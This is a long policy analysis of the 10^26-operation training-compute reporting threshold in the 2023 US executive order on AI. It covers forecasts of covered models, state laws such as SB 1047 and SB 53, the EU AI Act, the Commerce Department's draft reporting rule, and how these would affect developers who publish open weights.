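Forecasters expected the number of models above the threshold to rise steeply. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected 10 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. Its conservative scenario, in which investment stalls, had 61 models over the threshold by 2030, and its aggressive scenario had 528. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* independently forecast a median of 81 by the end of 2028. In Epoch AI's median scenario, 10^26 goes from the frontier of training compute in 2025 to about average among notable models in 2030. A threshold at the average would no longer apply only to the largest models, so the forecasts support Ng and Graham's prediction on this point.

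The forecasts, though, count models rather than the companies that would bear the burden of reporting, so one company that trains ten large models would add ten to the count. Epoch AI recommended a separate forecast of the number of developers involved, and that number matters more for the critics' argument.

Growth in training compute also paused soon after the forecasts came out. Each version of GPT had used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before, which would have put GPT-5 at 10^27 operations. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is 6.6 × 10^25. By that estimate, OpenAI would not have had to report its best model at the time under the 2023 rule, which people had expected to cover it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two reasons for the pause. Companies were short of chips, and a run of 10^27 operations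 would have tied up at least 200,000 of them for months. Companies had also found that extra training in step-by-step reasoning improved models more cheaply. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that the next run of 10^27 operations would probably not come until 2027. The pause was temporary because companies were building much larger datacenters at the time.

No developer of an open-weight model is known to have crossed the threshold. The largest open model with a well-founded estimate is still Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, at 3.8 × 10^25. The leading open models of late 2025 and January 2026 used less. Epoch AI's figures for DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5 are between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24, around a twentieth of the threshold. American export controls on chips are part of the reason. "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute," said Yutong Zhang, president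 of Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, is much larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active for each token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Training it past 10^26 operations would have taken about 160 trillion tokens. Thinking Machines, a well-funded American start-up, trained its open-weight model Inkling on 45 trillion tokens, according to NeuronFeed. Inkling has 41 billion active parameters, so its training took about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, a ninth of the order's threshold. If Thinking Machines kept its budget the same and relied on cheaper chips, it would reach 10^26 in about five and a half years. If its training compute instead grew fivefold a year, as that of the largest language models has since 2020, it would get there in 16 months.

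xAI may become the first to publish a model above 10^26. When the company released the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, Elon Musk promised that Grok 3 would follow within six months, as Jiang, in *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China*, reported. Musk repeated the promise in February 2026, according to TechBriefly (2026), but xAI does not appear to have released the weights since. If it does, the first open-weight model over the threshold will come from a company that trained it on about 200,000 chips, which is hardly the start-up the critics had in mind.

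Better training methods help explain why coverage has widened so little among open developers. The critics assumed that a small company would use cheaper computing to perform more operations. Many open developers instead used better methods to train with fewer operations, and their models were a few months behind the closed ones at a small fraction of the compute. This kept them under the threshold, but it also strengthened the case for lowering it.

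### How far would a lower number have reached?

Commerce never proposed a lower threshold for general models. Its draft reporting rule of September 2024 kept 10^26, and Trump revoked the order before the department finalized the rule. Commerce used the same figure in January 2025 in the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export controls on chips and models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* explains that the framework classed models above 10^26 as "controlled models". The controls applied to the weights of closed models and exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025.

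So Commerce left the threshold unchanged in the only two rules where it could have lowered it, and in one of them it gave open models a new exemption. But the record is short, because the Secretary's power to revise the threshold lasted less than fifteen months. DeepSeek-V3, the clearest evidence that a model could do a great deal with a thirtieth of 10^26 operations, appeared only in the last month. Nobody can know what a Secretary who took Mowshowitz's argument seriously would have done.

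The table gives examples of open-weight models that each threshold would have covered. Their training compute is either Epoch AI's estimate or calculated at six operations per parameter per token.

| Threshold | Open-weight models newly covered |
|---|---|
| 10^26 | None known |
| 10^25 | Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25), Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B (1.8 × 10^25), Inkling (1.1 × 10^25) |
| 10^24 | Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10^24), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (4.9 × 10^24), DeepSeek-V3.2 (4.2 × 10^24), Trinity Large (1.3 × 10^24) |
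| 10^23 | Llama 2 70B (8.4 × 10^23), Llama 3 8B (7.2 × 10^23), Llama 2 13B (1.6 × 10^23) |

A cut to 10^25 would have brought in Meta, Nvidia and, later, a rich start-up. At 10^24 the rule would have reached Arcee, which has 30 people, and at 10^23 it would have covered much of the open-weight field. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* found in 2024 that almost half of all models above 10^23 had downloadable weights, and that most of those lay between 10^23 and 10^24. Epoch AI counted 11 models above 10^23 in 2020 and 81 in 2024. A lowered threshold was therefore a more serious prospect for open developers than cheaper chips, because a single decision could have brought in as many of them as cheaper chips would in a decade.

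The European Union's AI Act shows that a lower threshold was politically possible. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", which obliges the developer to test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. Epoch AI had found 33 models above 10^25 by the middle of 2025. Guidelines that the European Commission issued that July set a much lower threshold for the Act's lighter duties, treating 10^23 operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Developers who publish their weights under a free licence are exempt from some of these lighter duties, unless their model is above the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission can also change the 10^25 figure. American critics could therefore cite a government that had set a lower threshold, though the EU chose its number independently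 rather than by cutting an earlier one.

### "Arbitrary and shifting"

The argument came up again in California in 2024, when State Senator Scott Wiener sponsored SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans. It used the order's threshold of 10^26 operations and also required that training cost more than $100 million. In a letter to Wiener dated 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the bill's "arbitrary and shifting thresholds" would burden start-ups.

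The firm made both forms of the argument and distinguished them more clearly than most critics of the order had. It objected that the thresholds might be lowered, since a new state office could change them from 2027 with no guardrails on the process and no guarantee of restraint. It also cited Epoch AI's finding that training compute was growing by a factor of 4.1 a year, and called it "a virtual certainty" that the bill would soon cover many start-ups. It compared the bill to American export controls of the 1990s on "supercomputers", whose speed limits would apply to a smartphone today. The analogy suits any limit on speed, including the order's threshold for clusters. But Presidents Clinton and Bush raised the export limit several times, so a government can keep a technical threshold up to date when exporters press for it.

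The letter's evidence is weaker than its argument. Andreessen Horowitz called the $100 million condition largely meaningless because even young AI companies routinely had training costs above it. Its evidence was that many start-ups, including some of its own, had raised well over $100 million. But the bill measured the cost of training one model, not the amount a company had raised. Arcee spent nearly half of all the money it had raised on one training run, which still cost only a fifth of the limit.

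The letter also says that at least three existing models exceeded the bill's threshold: Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and, probably, GPT-4. But it compares the models' entire training compute with a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations that applied to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. No one was known to have fine-tuned a model with anything like that much compute, which is 36 times what Meta used to train the largest Llama 2 from scratch. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is also below that threshold, at 2.1 × 10^25. No model was known at the time to have passed the bill's main threshold of 10^26.

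The letter's forecast of growth was more accurate. The firm predicted that the number of models above the line would at least triple within a year. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 has twelve models at 3 × 10^25 or more in total training compute, the measure the letter used, including one still in training. The number of models had quadrupled, but they came from just six developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu), not from the many start-ups that the letter expected.

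The firm's strongest point concerned people who build on open models. It read the bill as covering anyone who modified a covered model in any way, however little they spent, because the bill set no threshold for "covered model derivatives". But the bill placed its main duties on whoever had trained the covered model, or had fine-tuned one above a separate threshold, so a start-up that made small changes was not the developer. The drafting was hard to follow, though, and a mistake would have had much more serious consequences than under the order. According to the letter, a developer could be fined up to 10% of what it had spent on computing power for a first violation and 30% for any later one, or $19 million and $57 million for a $190 million run. Later in August the legislature amended the bill so that fine-tuning counted only if it also cost more than $10 million.

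The cost condition would have given small developers protection that the order lacked. At October 2026 prices, 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million, so the operation count would decide which models are covered. On the figures above, the price will fall below $100 million in a year or two. The cost condition would then decide coverage, and the effective threshold would rise as computing gets cheaper. By late 2030, $100 million would buy about 2.6 × 10^26 operations, and a model trained with less would be exempt. In the version that the legislature passed, the cost condition also remained in place after 2027, so an official who lowered the operation count still could not have covered developers who spent less than $100 million. The letter criticized the official's discretion but did not mention this limit on it.

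Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, but his reasons would not have reassured the firm for long, because they supported regulating smaller models too. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

### What later laws did with the number

American lawmakers who came afterwards mostly kept 10^26 and wrote in a test of the developer's size.

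| Rule | Training compute | Relief for small or open developers | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order (2023) | 10^26 | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | None above the line | In force |
| SB 1047, California (2024) | 10^26 | Training must cost over $100 million | Vetoed |
| AI Diffusion Framework (2025) | 10^26 | Published weights exempt | Withdrawn May 2025 |
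| SB 53, California (2025) | 10^26 | Heaviest duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York (2025) | 10^26 | $500 million in yearly revenue, as amended | Signed December 2025 |

SB 53, which Wiener also wrote, has two tiers. Any developer who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish basic information about it and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a full plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of their assessments. The operation count includes later fine-tuning, but a company becomes a "frontier developer" only if it uses that much compute itself, so a start-up that adapts someone else's large model is not covered. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, set a threshold of $100 million in total spending on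 training such models and exempted academic research. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after the legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

A revenue test deals with widening coverage more directly than any change to the compute threshold could. If 10^26 operations cost $1 million in 2040, a small company that crosses the threshold would still be in the lighter tier because its revenue is low. But a start-up with billions from investors and nothing to sell could also stay in that tier while training the largest model in the world.

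Ng had warned that reporting requirements tend to grow heavier, and between 2023 and 2025 the duties that American lawmakers attached to the 10^26 threshold did, although the number did not change. The order required reports to the government, while SB 53 requires publication and lets the state seek fines of up to $1 million for a violation. A federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 used the same threshold with no revenue test, and would have barred developers from deploying a model above it unless they took part in a government testing programme.

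SB 53 also handles revision differently from the order. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise every year on whether to update the law's definitions, including the threshold, but only the legislature can change them. A developer who fears a lower threshold would see the proposal in a bill and could argue against it before legislators voted.

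## What would reporting have meant for a developer that publishes its weights?

As far as outsiders know, nobody has trained an open-weight model with more than 10^26 operations, so nobody has had to report one. But the order and the rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in September 2024 are detailed enough to work through a hypothetical case.

Suppose an American company plans one training run above the threshold and intends to publish the weights. Under the draft, as printed in the Federal Register, the company would email the Bureau on the 15th of January, April, July and October about any such run it was conducting or planning for the next six months. The Bureau would reply with questions. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to supply anything missing, and seven days to clarify anything unclear.

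If the run began on 1 June and lasted 100 days, and the company had settled its plans by New Year, it would send notices in January, April, July and October. If it trained nothing else of that size, it would then send one short email a quarter for seven quarters to confirm this. The last email would go out 22 months after the run ended.

### Before and after release

The duty to report training plans makes as much sense for an open developer as for a closed one. So does the duty to describe how the company protects training from sophisticated attackers. If an attacker planted a hidden fault during training, every later download of the weights would contain it.

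The order also required the company to report the "ownership and possession" of the weights. This is easy before release. Afterwards, the company may still hold any rights its licence reserves, but anyone with an internet connection can possess a copy, and the company cannot list everyone who has one. The order did not specify whether a report had to account for copies outside the company.

The duty to describe how the company protects the weights fits these developers worst, because the weights are no longer secret after release. The duty does make sense before release, when a thief could take a model that the company hasn't finished testing or decided whether to publish. Mozilla (2024), which makes the open-source Firefox browser, told the Bureau that its reasoning on cybersecurity was "clearly tailored to companies with private code bases" and asked how it applied to projects whose weights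 and datasets were already public. Mozilla added that openness can improve security through public red-teaming and bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws.

This duty did not ban publishing weights, though some readers thought it did. A milder and more plausible objection is that if a company has to tell national security officials that nothing protects its weights, it may well conclude that they disapprove. The Bureau's explanation of the draft gave some grounds for this conclusion. One aim was to find out whether "adequate safeguards are in place to prevent the theft or misuse" of these models by foreign adversaries, who have no need to steal a model that anyone can download.

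Neither the order nor the draft rule set a minimum level of protection for model weights, and the order left the question of open weights to a separate study. The duty to report on protection would probably have put slight pressure on a developer that publishes its weights. One sentence in the rule, ending this duty on the day of release, would have removed that pressure.

Test results matter more for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer cannot withdraw the weights if someone later finds a danger. But the draft's timetable did not ensure that the government would see the results before the developer published the weights. In the example above, officials would have known about the run since January, and it ends on 8 September. If the company finished its tests and published the weights on 1 October, its next notice would be due on 15 October. Its answers to the Bureau's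 questions, including the test results, could arrive as late as mid-November, six weeks after the weights were published.

The results might also describe a safer model than the one people used. SIIA (2024), a trade association of software and information companies, pointed out that developers build many safeguards partly into the application around a model, such as filters on requests, and asked for a questionnaire that reflected this. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without that application and fine-tune away the safeguards inside the model. To learn much about the risk of release, officials would have needed tests of the model with its safeguards removed. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model covered models that someone could easily modify to be dangerous, but section 4.2 did not require developers to test modified versions.

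### Who reports for a project with no company?

The order required "companies" to report models but did not define the word. It required "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities" to report computing clusters. A lawyer could have argued from this difference that a loose association of universities and volunteers did not have to report its model, although whoever owned the computing cluster still had to report it.

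The draft rule defined a company as any organised group of people, whether or not it sought a profit, and gave academic institutions and research centres as examples. It also extended the reporting duty to individual citizens, permanent residents and anyone located in the United States.

The draft did not make clear who within a group should file. Mozilla gave the example of an American programmer who contributes in their spare time to a large open-source project that eventually crosses the threshold. The programmer may not know who started the project, where that person lives or what the project's next steps are. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation, part of a technology policy think tank, similarly argued that open projects often have no clear owner, and that central reporting could discourage people who contribute informally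 or from abroad.

The draft placed the duty to report on whoever was "conducting" a training run, which in ordinary English would not include a volunteer who fixes a bug. The duty is harder to assign when eleven groups each supply 10^25 operations to one run. Together they cross the threshold, but no group does so alone, and the draft did not explain whether they all had to file or could choose one to do it.

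The gap for projects with no owner was real, but it would have affected very few people. An organisation that can lend a project enough chips for a run of this size can also afford legal advice. The largest American open-weight models come from companies such as Meta and Nvidia, so it is clear who owns them. The Center for Data Innovation asked the Bureau to consider adjusting the reports for open-source models in general, without distinguishing those companies from projects that have no owner.

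Organisations formed under foreign law had no duty to report their models. An American company that published its weights would therefore have had to file reports while Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China did not. Section 4.2 partly addressed this gap by also requiring Commerce to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained very large models on their machines. Neither rule would have covered a foreign developer using its own chips.

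People who fine-tuned a released model also didn't have to report unless their own run crossed the threshold. Narayanan and colleagues had read the order the same way in 2023 and considered this a limitation, since cheap fine-tuning can make a model behave very differently. Exempting smaller runs protected small developers, but it also made the government's records less reliable. Someone could remove a model's safeguards without reporting it, and the records would still describe the safeguards.

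What counted as a "training run" was also unclear. CCIA (2024), a trade association of computer and internet companies, complained about this and asked for a list of activities that did not count. A developer might use 9 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and another 2 × 10^25 for further training some months later. The developer had to report this training if it counted as one run, but not if it counted as two.

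### What a report costs

The government collected model reports at least once. In January 2024 the Bureau sent its mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The Bureau did not name these companies in the later proposal.

SIIA's comments suggest what the survey covered. The association wanted the Bureau to ask whether companies had the right safeguards, and to focus less on whether they would "pause" development or deployment. It also wanted the questions to reflect the limited role that outside evaluators play in a company's decision to release a model. A developer that publishes its weights can pause deployment only before publication, because it can't switch off access afterward as a closed developer can.

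For the standing rule, the Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. It described them all as "well-resourced technology companies" and estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. If there were 15 companies, each would spend an average of about 333 hours a year, or two months of one person's work.

The trade associations disputed this estimate. CCIA, whose members have combined annual revenue of about $250 billion, wrote that it "vastly underestimates" the work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said a report would involve the people who run the computing infrastructure, build the models, test them and forecast customers' demand for computing, as well as lawyers. CCIA, the Chamber and SIIA all asked for less frequent reports, and CCIA also asked for 60 days to answer questions.

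None of the three offered its own estimate of the hours. SIIA cited its members' experience, but quarterly reporting had not begun and never did. None of the companies that answered the January survey seems to have published how long it took. The evidence on the burden therefore consists of a regulator's forecast and objections from the industry it proposed to regulate, and neither is about a company that publishes its weights.

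Still, unless the estimate is very wrong, reporting would cost little compared with a run of this size. The table compares the cost of a year of reporting with that of one training run, assuming staff time costs $200 an hour. The top row uses the October 2026 price of 10^26 operations.

| Cost of the training run | Reporting cost at 333 hours | Reporting cost at 3,330 hours |
|---|---|---|
| $190 million | 0.04% | 0.4% |
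| $20 million | 0.3% | 3% |
| $1 million | 7% | 67% |

Even if reporting took ten times as many hours as the Bureau estimated, it would add less than half a percent to the cost of a $190 million run. This is the best reply to the claim that the order burdened open developers. But it gets weaker as computing gets cheaper, because reporting takes the same number of hours however little the run costs, as the lower rows illustrate. Lowering the threshold would have immediately covered cheaper runs, such as Arcee's $20 million run. The lower rows probably overstate the cost of reporting, though, because a small company with one model on rented chips would presumably need fewer hours than a company with several models and its own datacenters.

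A reporting rule that covers both large and small companies favours the large ones, because a fixed cost is a larger share of a small company's budget. But no small companies were covered at the 10^26 threshold. On that basis, Commerce certified that the rule would have no significant impact on a substantial number of small entities, a category that includes businesses with up to $47 million in yearly revenue. SIIA worried about the burden on start-ups "eager to leverage AI", but a start-up that only used AI had nothing to report. Trade associations for large companies also used their comments to ask for less reporting, which is odd if the largest companies wanted the rule as a barrier to competitors.

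The Bureau expected the number of covered developers to rise as the technology spread, but added that the Secretary's updates to the technical conditions "may limit" the increase. Updates could do so only by raising the threshold or otherwise narrowing the rule, and the wording did not commit the Secretary to either. Mozilla, one of the best-known open-source organisations, wanted a firmer promise and asked the Bureau to review the thresholds at least every six months so that the rule stayed focused on frontier models. Critics in 2023 had worried that officials would change the number, but a year later Mozilla was worried that they would not change it often enough.

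Other comments called for longer reports. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asked for wider quarterly reporting, a confidential channel for employees of AI companies and a registry of large collections of chips (Chaudhry (2024), in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*). Mozilla suggested questions about training data and about tests for bias. Critics who expected the paperwork to grow were right that people would ask for more of it, including some supporters of open source such as Mozilla.

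A developer could have avoided reporting by staying just below the threshold, as Narayanan and colleagues had warned. They thought the rule might encourage more efficient training methods, but that the money saved by efficiency was a much stronger incentive. The staff time needed for reporting would hardly persuade a company to build a weaker model, but a wish for secrecy might, since the company had to reveal its plans six months ahead. The Defense Production Act forbids publication of such information unless the President finds that withholding it would harm national defence, but SIIA still considered email a poor way to send it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the only open-weight model from those years within a factor of five of the threshold, used 38% of the compute needed to reach it. A company trying to make the most of the exemption would have used more, though a single model is weak evidence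 either way.

### Was the Defense Production Act meant for this?

A company could also object that the President had no power to demand the reports. Chilson (2024) made this argument to a House subcommittee on 21 March 2024, in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, was then head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies.

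Presidents have typically used the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, to move government orders to the front of a manufacturer's queue, and sometimes to pay for extra capacity. Chilson argued that section 4.2 instead demanded confidential documents, with no end date, from companies that might have no government contract, and that if it affected production at all, it discouraged it. Chilson also argued that a general reference to the Act could not give the President a power to regulate that the Constitution assigns to Congress, which was considering dozens of AI bills at the time. Chilson added that the Act was for emergencies and that there was none, since AI had developed over decades and the United States was already ahead.

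Six months later, the Bureau's proposal set out a legal basis that the order had left vague, though it did not mention Chilson. The Act lets the President require reports from "any person" as needed to administer it, including information for "industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base". The Bureau reasoned that makers of aircraft, sensors and cybersecurity software were already using AI, so the government had to know which companies were building the most powerful models and whether those models were reliable and secure enough for defence work.

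The Bureau had the stronger argument on the narrow question of whether it could collect information. Chilson accepted that the government commonly used this part of the Act for industrial surveys, and the passage that the Bureau quoted does not require an emergency. Chilson's argument is stronger against the particular questions. A study of industrial capacity does not obviously need to cover whether a chatbot can copy itself or help someone make a biological weapon. The Bureau said the answers would show whether to invest in defences against such abilities, which is possible but very different from measuring industrial capacity.

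The legal basis is even weaker for open weights. A defence contractor can download an open-weight model, inspect it and run it on its own machines, so publication largely provides the availability the Bureau wanted. Once the weights are public, asking how well the developer guards them does little to serve that purpose.

The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the draft rule but also urged Congress to authorise it explicitly. A statute would have answered Chilson's constitutional objection regardless of what the Act allowed. Congress did not pass one, and the dispute does not appear to have reached a court.

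### The revocation, and a rule left unfinished

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revoking order, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), lists it as one of 78 presidential actions to cancel. The stated reasons concern diversity programmes, the border and climate policy. The text does not mention the threshold, open models or the burden of reporting, so the critics got the result they wanted, but the order did not address their arguments.

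The same document required two White House officials to review all agency actions under the cancelled orders and to rescind, replace or amend them where appropriate. Three days later, the President signed a separate AI order that set up a process for revoking actions taken under Biden's order, as Route Fifty's *Trump signs AI executive order* (2025) reported. The law firm Wiley told clients in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025) that the fate of many projects begun under Biden's order was uncertain.

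The reporting rule stopped at the proposal stage. FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231* lists the September 2024 proposal as the docket's only Federal Register document, with no final rule or notice of withdrawal. The policy archive AGORA also still classes the rule as proposed and not enacted, in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

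The Bureau had cited three sources of authority for the rule: the Defense Production Act, a 2012 executive order that passed the President's powers under the Act to Commerce, and Biden's order. Of these, Trump revoked only Biden's order. Under the Bureau's reading of the Act, Commerce could still send another mandatory survey to AI companies, including those that publish their weights, and Chilson's objections would apply to that survey too.

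## What did the government ask about open weights, and what was it told?

In early 2024, two parts of the Commerce Department were carrying out the order: the Bureau of Industry and Security was collecting its first reports from developers of the largest models, and NTIA was preparing the study of open weights. NTIA took 119 of its 270 days to prepare its questions and allowed 30 for answers, which left 121 for writing its report to the President. Although section 4.6 of the order did not mention the 10^26 threshold, NTIA asked the public about it directly.

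### The fear of export controls

An export control forbids companies to send certain goods, software or technical information abroad without a licence. A chip maker can obey such a rule and still sell at home, but a developer who posts model weights on the internet makes them available in every country at once. If the government required a licence to export weights, developers would in effect need a licence to publish them. Narayanan and colleagues had been relieved to find no licensing in the order.

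Supporters of open models had some reason to expect export controls. In October 2023 The Atlantic reported that Commerce was considering a blockade on general-purpose AI programs as well as on chips. In December Alan Estevez, the Under Secretary who ran the Bureau, said in a talk at Georgetown University that officials were discussing large language models and that one of his teams was working on the answer. *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), a letter that 23 organisations and 24 academics sent to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on 25 March, cites both statements in its footnotes. As quoted there, Estevez did not mention open weights or a compute figure. But the Bureau also received the reports on the largest models, so it was easy to imagine that the reports would lead to controls.

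The signatories asked for a public comment period before any such control took effect. They recalled that American limits on encryption in early web browsers had held back international e-commerce, and argued that limits on weights would also hamper safety testing, which often requires access to open models. They expected a licensing system to hurt small firms most. They wanted the agencies responsible for competition, civil rights and science to have a say, as well as those responsible for national security. They sent copies to Estevez, the head of NTIA, and Bruce Reed and Ben Buchanan at the White House.

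Their fear was half right, since the export controls of January 2025 covered model weights but exempted published ones. The exemption had a precedent. In its own comment to NTIA, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) pointed out that existing controls on cybersecurity software did not apply to code that anyone can download. CDT is a civil liberties group whose adviser Kevin Bankston was one of the letter's two contacts.

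### What NTIA asked

NTIA published the request for comment in the Federal Register on 26 February 2024. It contained nine numbered questions with 39 lettered sub-questions, and NTIA told commenters they did not have to answer them all. Richards (2024), who signed the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's comment, complained that the comment period was too short.

NTIA spent three paragraphs of its introduction on the possible benefits of open weights, then one on the risks. It said that small businesses and academics could adapt models they could not afford to train, outside experts could inspect the models, and civil society groups could use them to resist authoritarian governments. Among the risks, NTIA noted that fine-tuning was getting cheaper and that people might use open models to work out attacks on closed ones. Its examples of specific harms were fake intimate images made without the subjects'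 consent and mass disinformation.

The order's drafters had rarer and more serious dangers in mind, and their definition of a dual-use foundation model listed weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyber attacks and systems that evade human control. NTIA quoted the definition but stopped just before the list. Its notice asked in general terms about threats to infrastructure, public health and defence, but did not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. A small image model is enough to make a fake intimate image, so a threshold of 10^26 operations plainly does not help against that harm. Whether it helps against an engineered pandemic is a much harder question, and NTIA did little to direct commenters to it.

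NTIA gave the benefits prominence, but this is weak evidence that it had taken sides, since its list of questions asked about risks before benefits. It also cited people with quite different views. On the advantages of openness, it cited a Stanford paper by Rishi Bommasani, one of the three academics who had called the order good news, and his colleagues. On licences, it cited Hugging Face's blog. On the dangers, it relied on Zoe Brammer, whose study for the Institute for Security and Technology examined how a model's risk changes as more people gain access to it. CDT later listed *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, among papers that warn of catastrophe, but NTIA cited it only to support the point that open models can help people with fewer resources.

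In question 8(b), NTIA noted that the Secretary of Commerce could change the reporting threshold. It asked whether the amount of compute, "such as the cutoff of 10^26", was a useful long-term basis for thresholds meant to mitigate risk, particularly the risks of widely available weights. In question 8(c), it asked for "more robust risk metrics" that would last, and asked whether it should look at models outside the order's definition.

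NTIA did not name any critic in connection with either question, though critics may have influenced both. Delangue, Ng and Sinofsky had all attacked the threshold in the preceding months, and the request for metrics that will "stand the test of time" sounds like a response to Sinofsky's complaint that fixed numbers age badly. But NTIA's footnotes show only that its staff had read some work by people who were sceptical of compute thresholds. The staff also had their own reason to ask, because the order called its figures interim and told the Secretary to update them. The last part of 8(c) seems not to have come from the November letter to President Biden, since the letter's signatories had called the definition overly broad, whereas NTIA was asking whether it should look beyond that definition.

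The order used its 10^26 threshold to decide who had to send a report. In Question 8(b), NTIA asked instead about thresholds that would reduce risk, without specifying what would happen to a model that crossed one. A measure can be good enough for requiring a report but much too crude for banning publication, so two commenters could agree completely about how well compute predicts danger and still give opposite answers.

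### When are weights "widely available"?

The order required a study of models whose weights are widely available but did not define "widely available." NTIA asked whether the definition should depend on how many entities receive the weights, and suggested 10,000 or a million as possible cutoffs.

Castro (2024), the director of the Center for Data Innovation, gave the most precise answer, borrowing a test from the US Internal Revenue Service. Under that test, a tax-exempt organisation has made a document widely available if it tells people where to find it, provides it in a format that allows an exact copy, and lets anyone have it free of charge and without special hardware or software. Castro would therefore count any model that its developer has posted on a public website, however few people have downloaded it. Castro would also count models on Hugging Face that users must request access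 to if the site approves every request automatically, but apparently not if the developer reviews each one.

A rule using this definition would leave out a developer who screened each applicant, even though any approved applicant could then post the weights publicly. The tax test also fits large models imperfectly, because anyone can download a 70-billion-parameter model but few people own the hardware to run it. In its comment, Hugging Face distinguished weights that are available from weights that people can actually use. It also cared more about the variety of people with access than about their number, and suggested that an independent organisation could grant access for particular research projects.

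Others doubted that NTIA needed a strict definition. Meta (2024) described a spectrum of openness and wanted developers to decide separately about each part of a model. Meta had held back some of its own models, including Audiobox, which it released only to a small group of researchers because people might use it to impersonate a voice. In the Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA)*, Chilson and Whitehair (2024) proposed calling a model open if the developer had posted its weights in at least one freely accessible place. They meant this only as a description, since they thought the law should treat open and closed models alike.

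### Answers on the threshold

Castro gave the most direct no to question 8(b), writing that there was "no evidence" that models above a compute threshold posed novel risks that called for special treatment. This was true in March 2024, but there could hardly have been any evidence, because no model was known to have used more than 10^26 operations. The order required reports on such models partly so that officials could learn what they could do. The lack of evidence was therefore a poor argument against requiring reports, though it was a good reason not to restrict the models.

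Castro also cited a 2023 paper by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, who argued that the sudden jumps in ability reported in language models often resulted from how researchers scored the tests. Steady improvement can look like a sudden jump if a test gives credit only when every step of a task is right. On a ten-step task, a model that gets each step right half the time will pass 0.1% of the time. At 80% accuracy per step it will pass 11% of the time, and at 95% it will pass 60%.

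This is a reason to worry less about surprises, but it does not count against compute thresholds. If ability rises smoothly with compute, compute is a better guide to ability than it would be if abilities appeared without warning. All-or-nothing scores are also not always misleading. Someone trying to make a pathogen needs every step to work, so for them the jump from 0.1% to 60% would be real.

Hugging Face gave a fuller answer. It objected to any threshold based on a single variable, whether training compute or something else, because such a threshold would give little reliable information about what a model can do and would shift "with time and incentives". It listed four things to examine in any threshold: how robust it is, what it triggers, how officials would enforce it, and whether anyone could verify it. NTIA's question had left out the second, what the threshold would trigger. Hugging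 Face recommended that a threshold at first trigger only voluntary reporting, so that regulators could gain experience and developers could improve their tests.

This was less than the order already required. Hugging Face wanted developers to disclose which replicable evaluations they had run, while the order required the results of red-team tests. Its preference for replicable tests makes sense, since outsiders can repeat them, while the outcome of a red-team exercise depends on who the testers were and what they thought to try. But a list of tests does not show what the developer found, and if the scheme is voluntary, a company with alarming results has the least reason to take part.

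Elsewhere in its comment, Hugging Face discussed cloned voices and fake intimate images, the latter of which it considered the most serious and pressing risk. There it wrote that "the most concerning models fall well below proposed thresholds for dual use", and that a developer with moderate resources could easily train one from scratch. This was a sound answer to NTIA's notice, but it does not settle whether the largest models might bring other dangers. Someone who worries mainly about biological weapons could accept everything Hugging Face wrote about images and still want reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

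The signatories of the civil society letter dealt with compute in half a sentence, urging Raimondo to develop "better proxies for risk that are not solely based on" training compute. In a footnote they quoted Bommasani, who had written in November 2023 that nobody had shown that compute reliably predicted results on risk evaluations, and that it measured what a developer had spent, which is very different from a model's effect on society.

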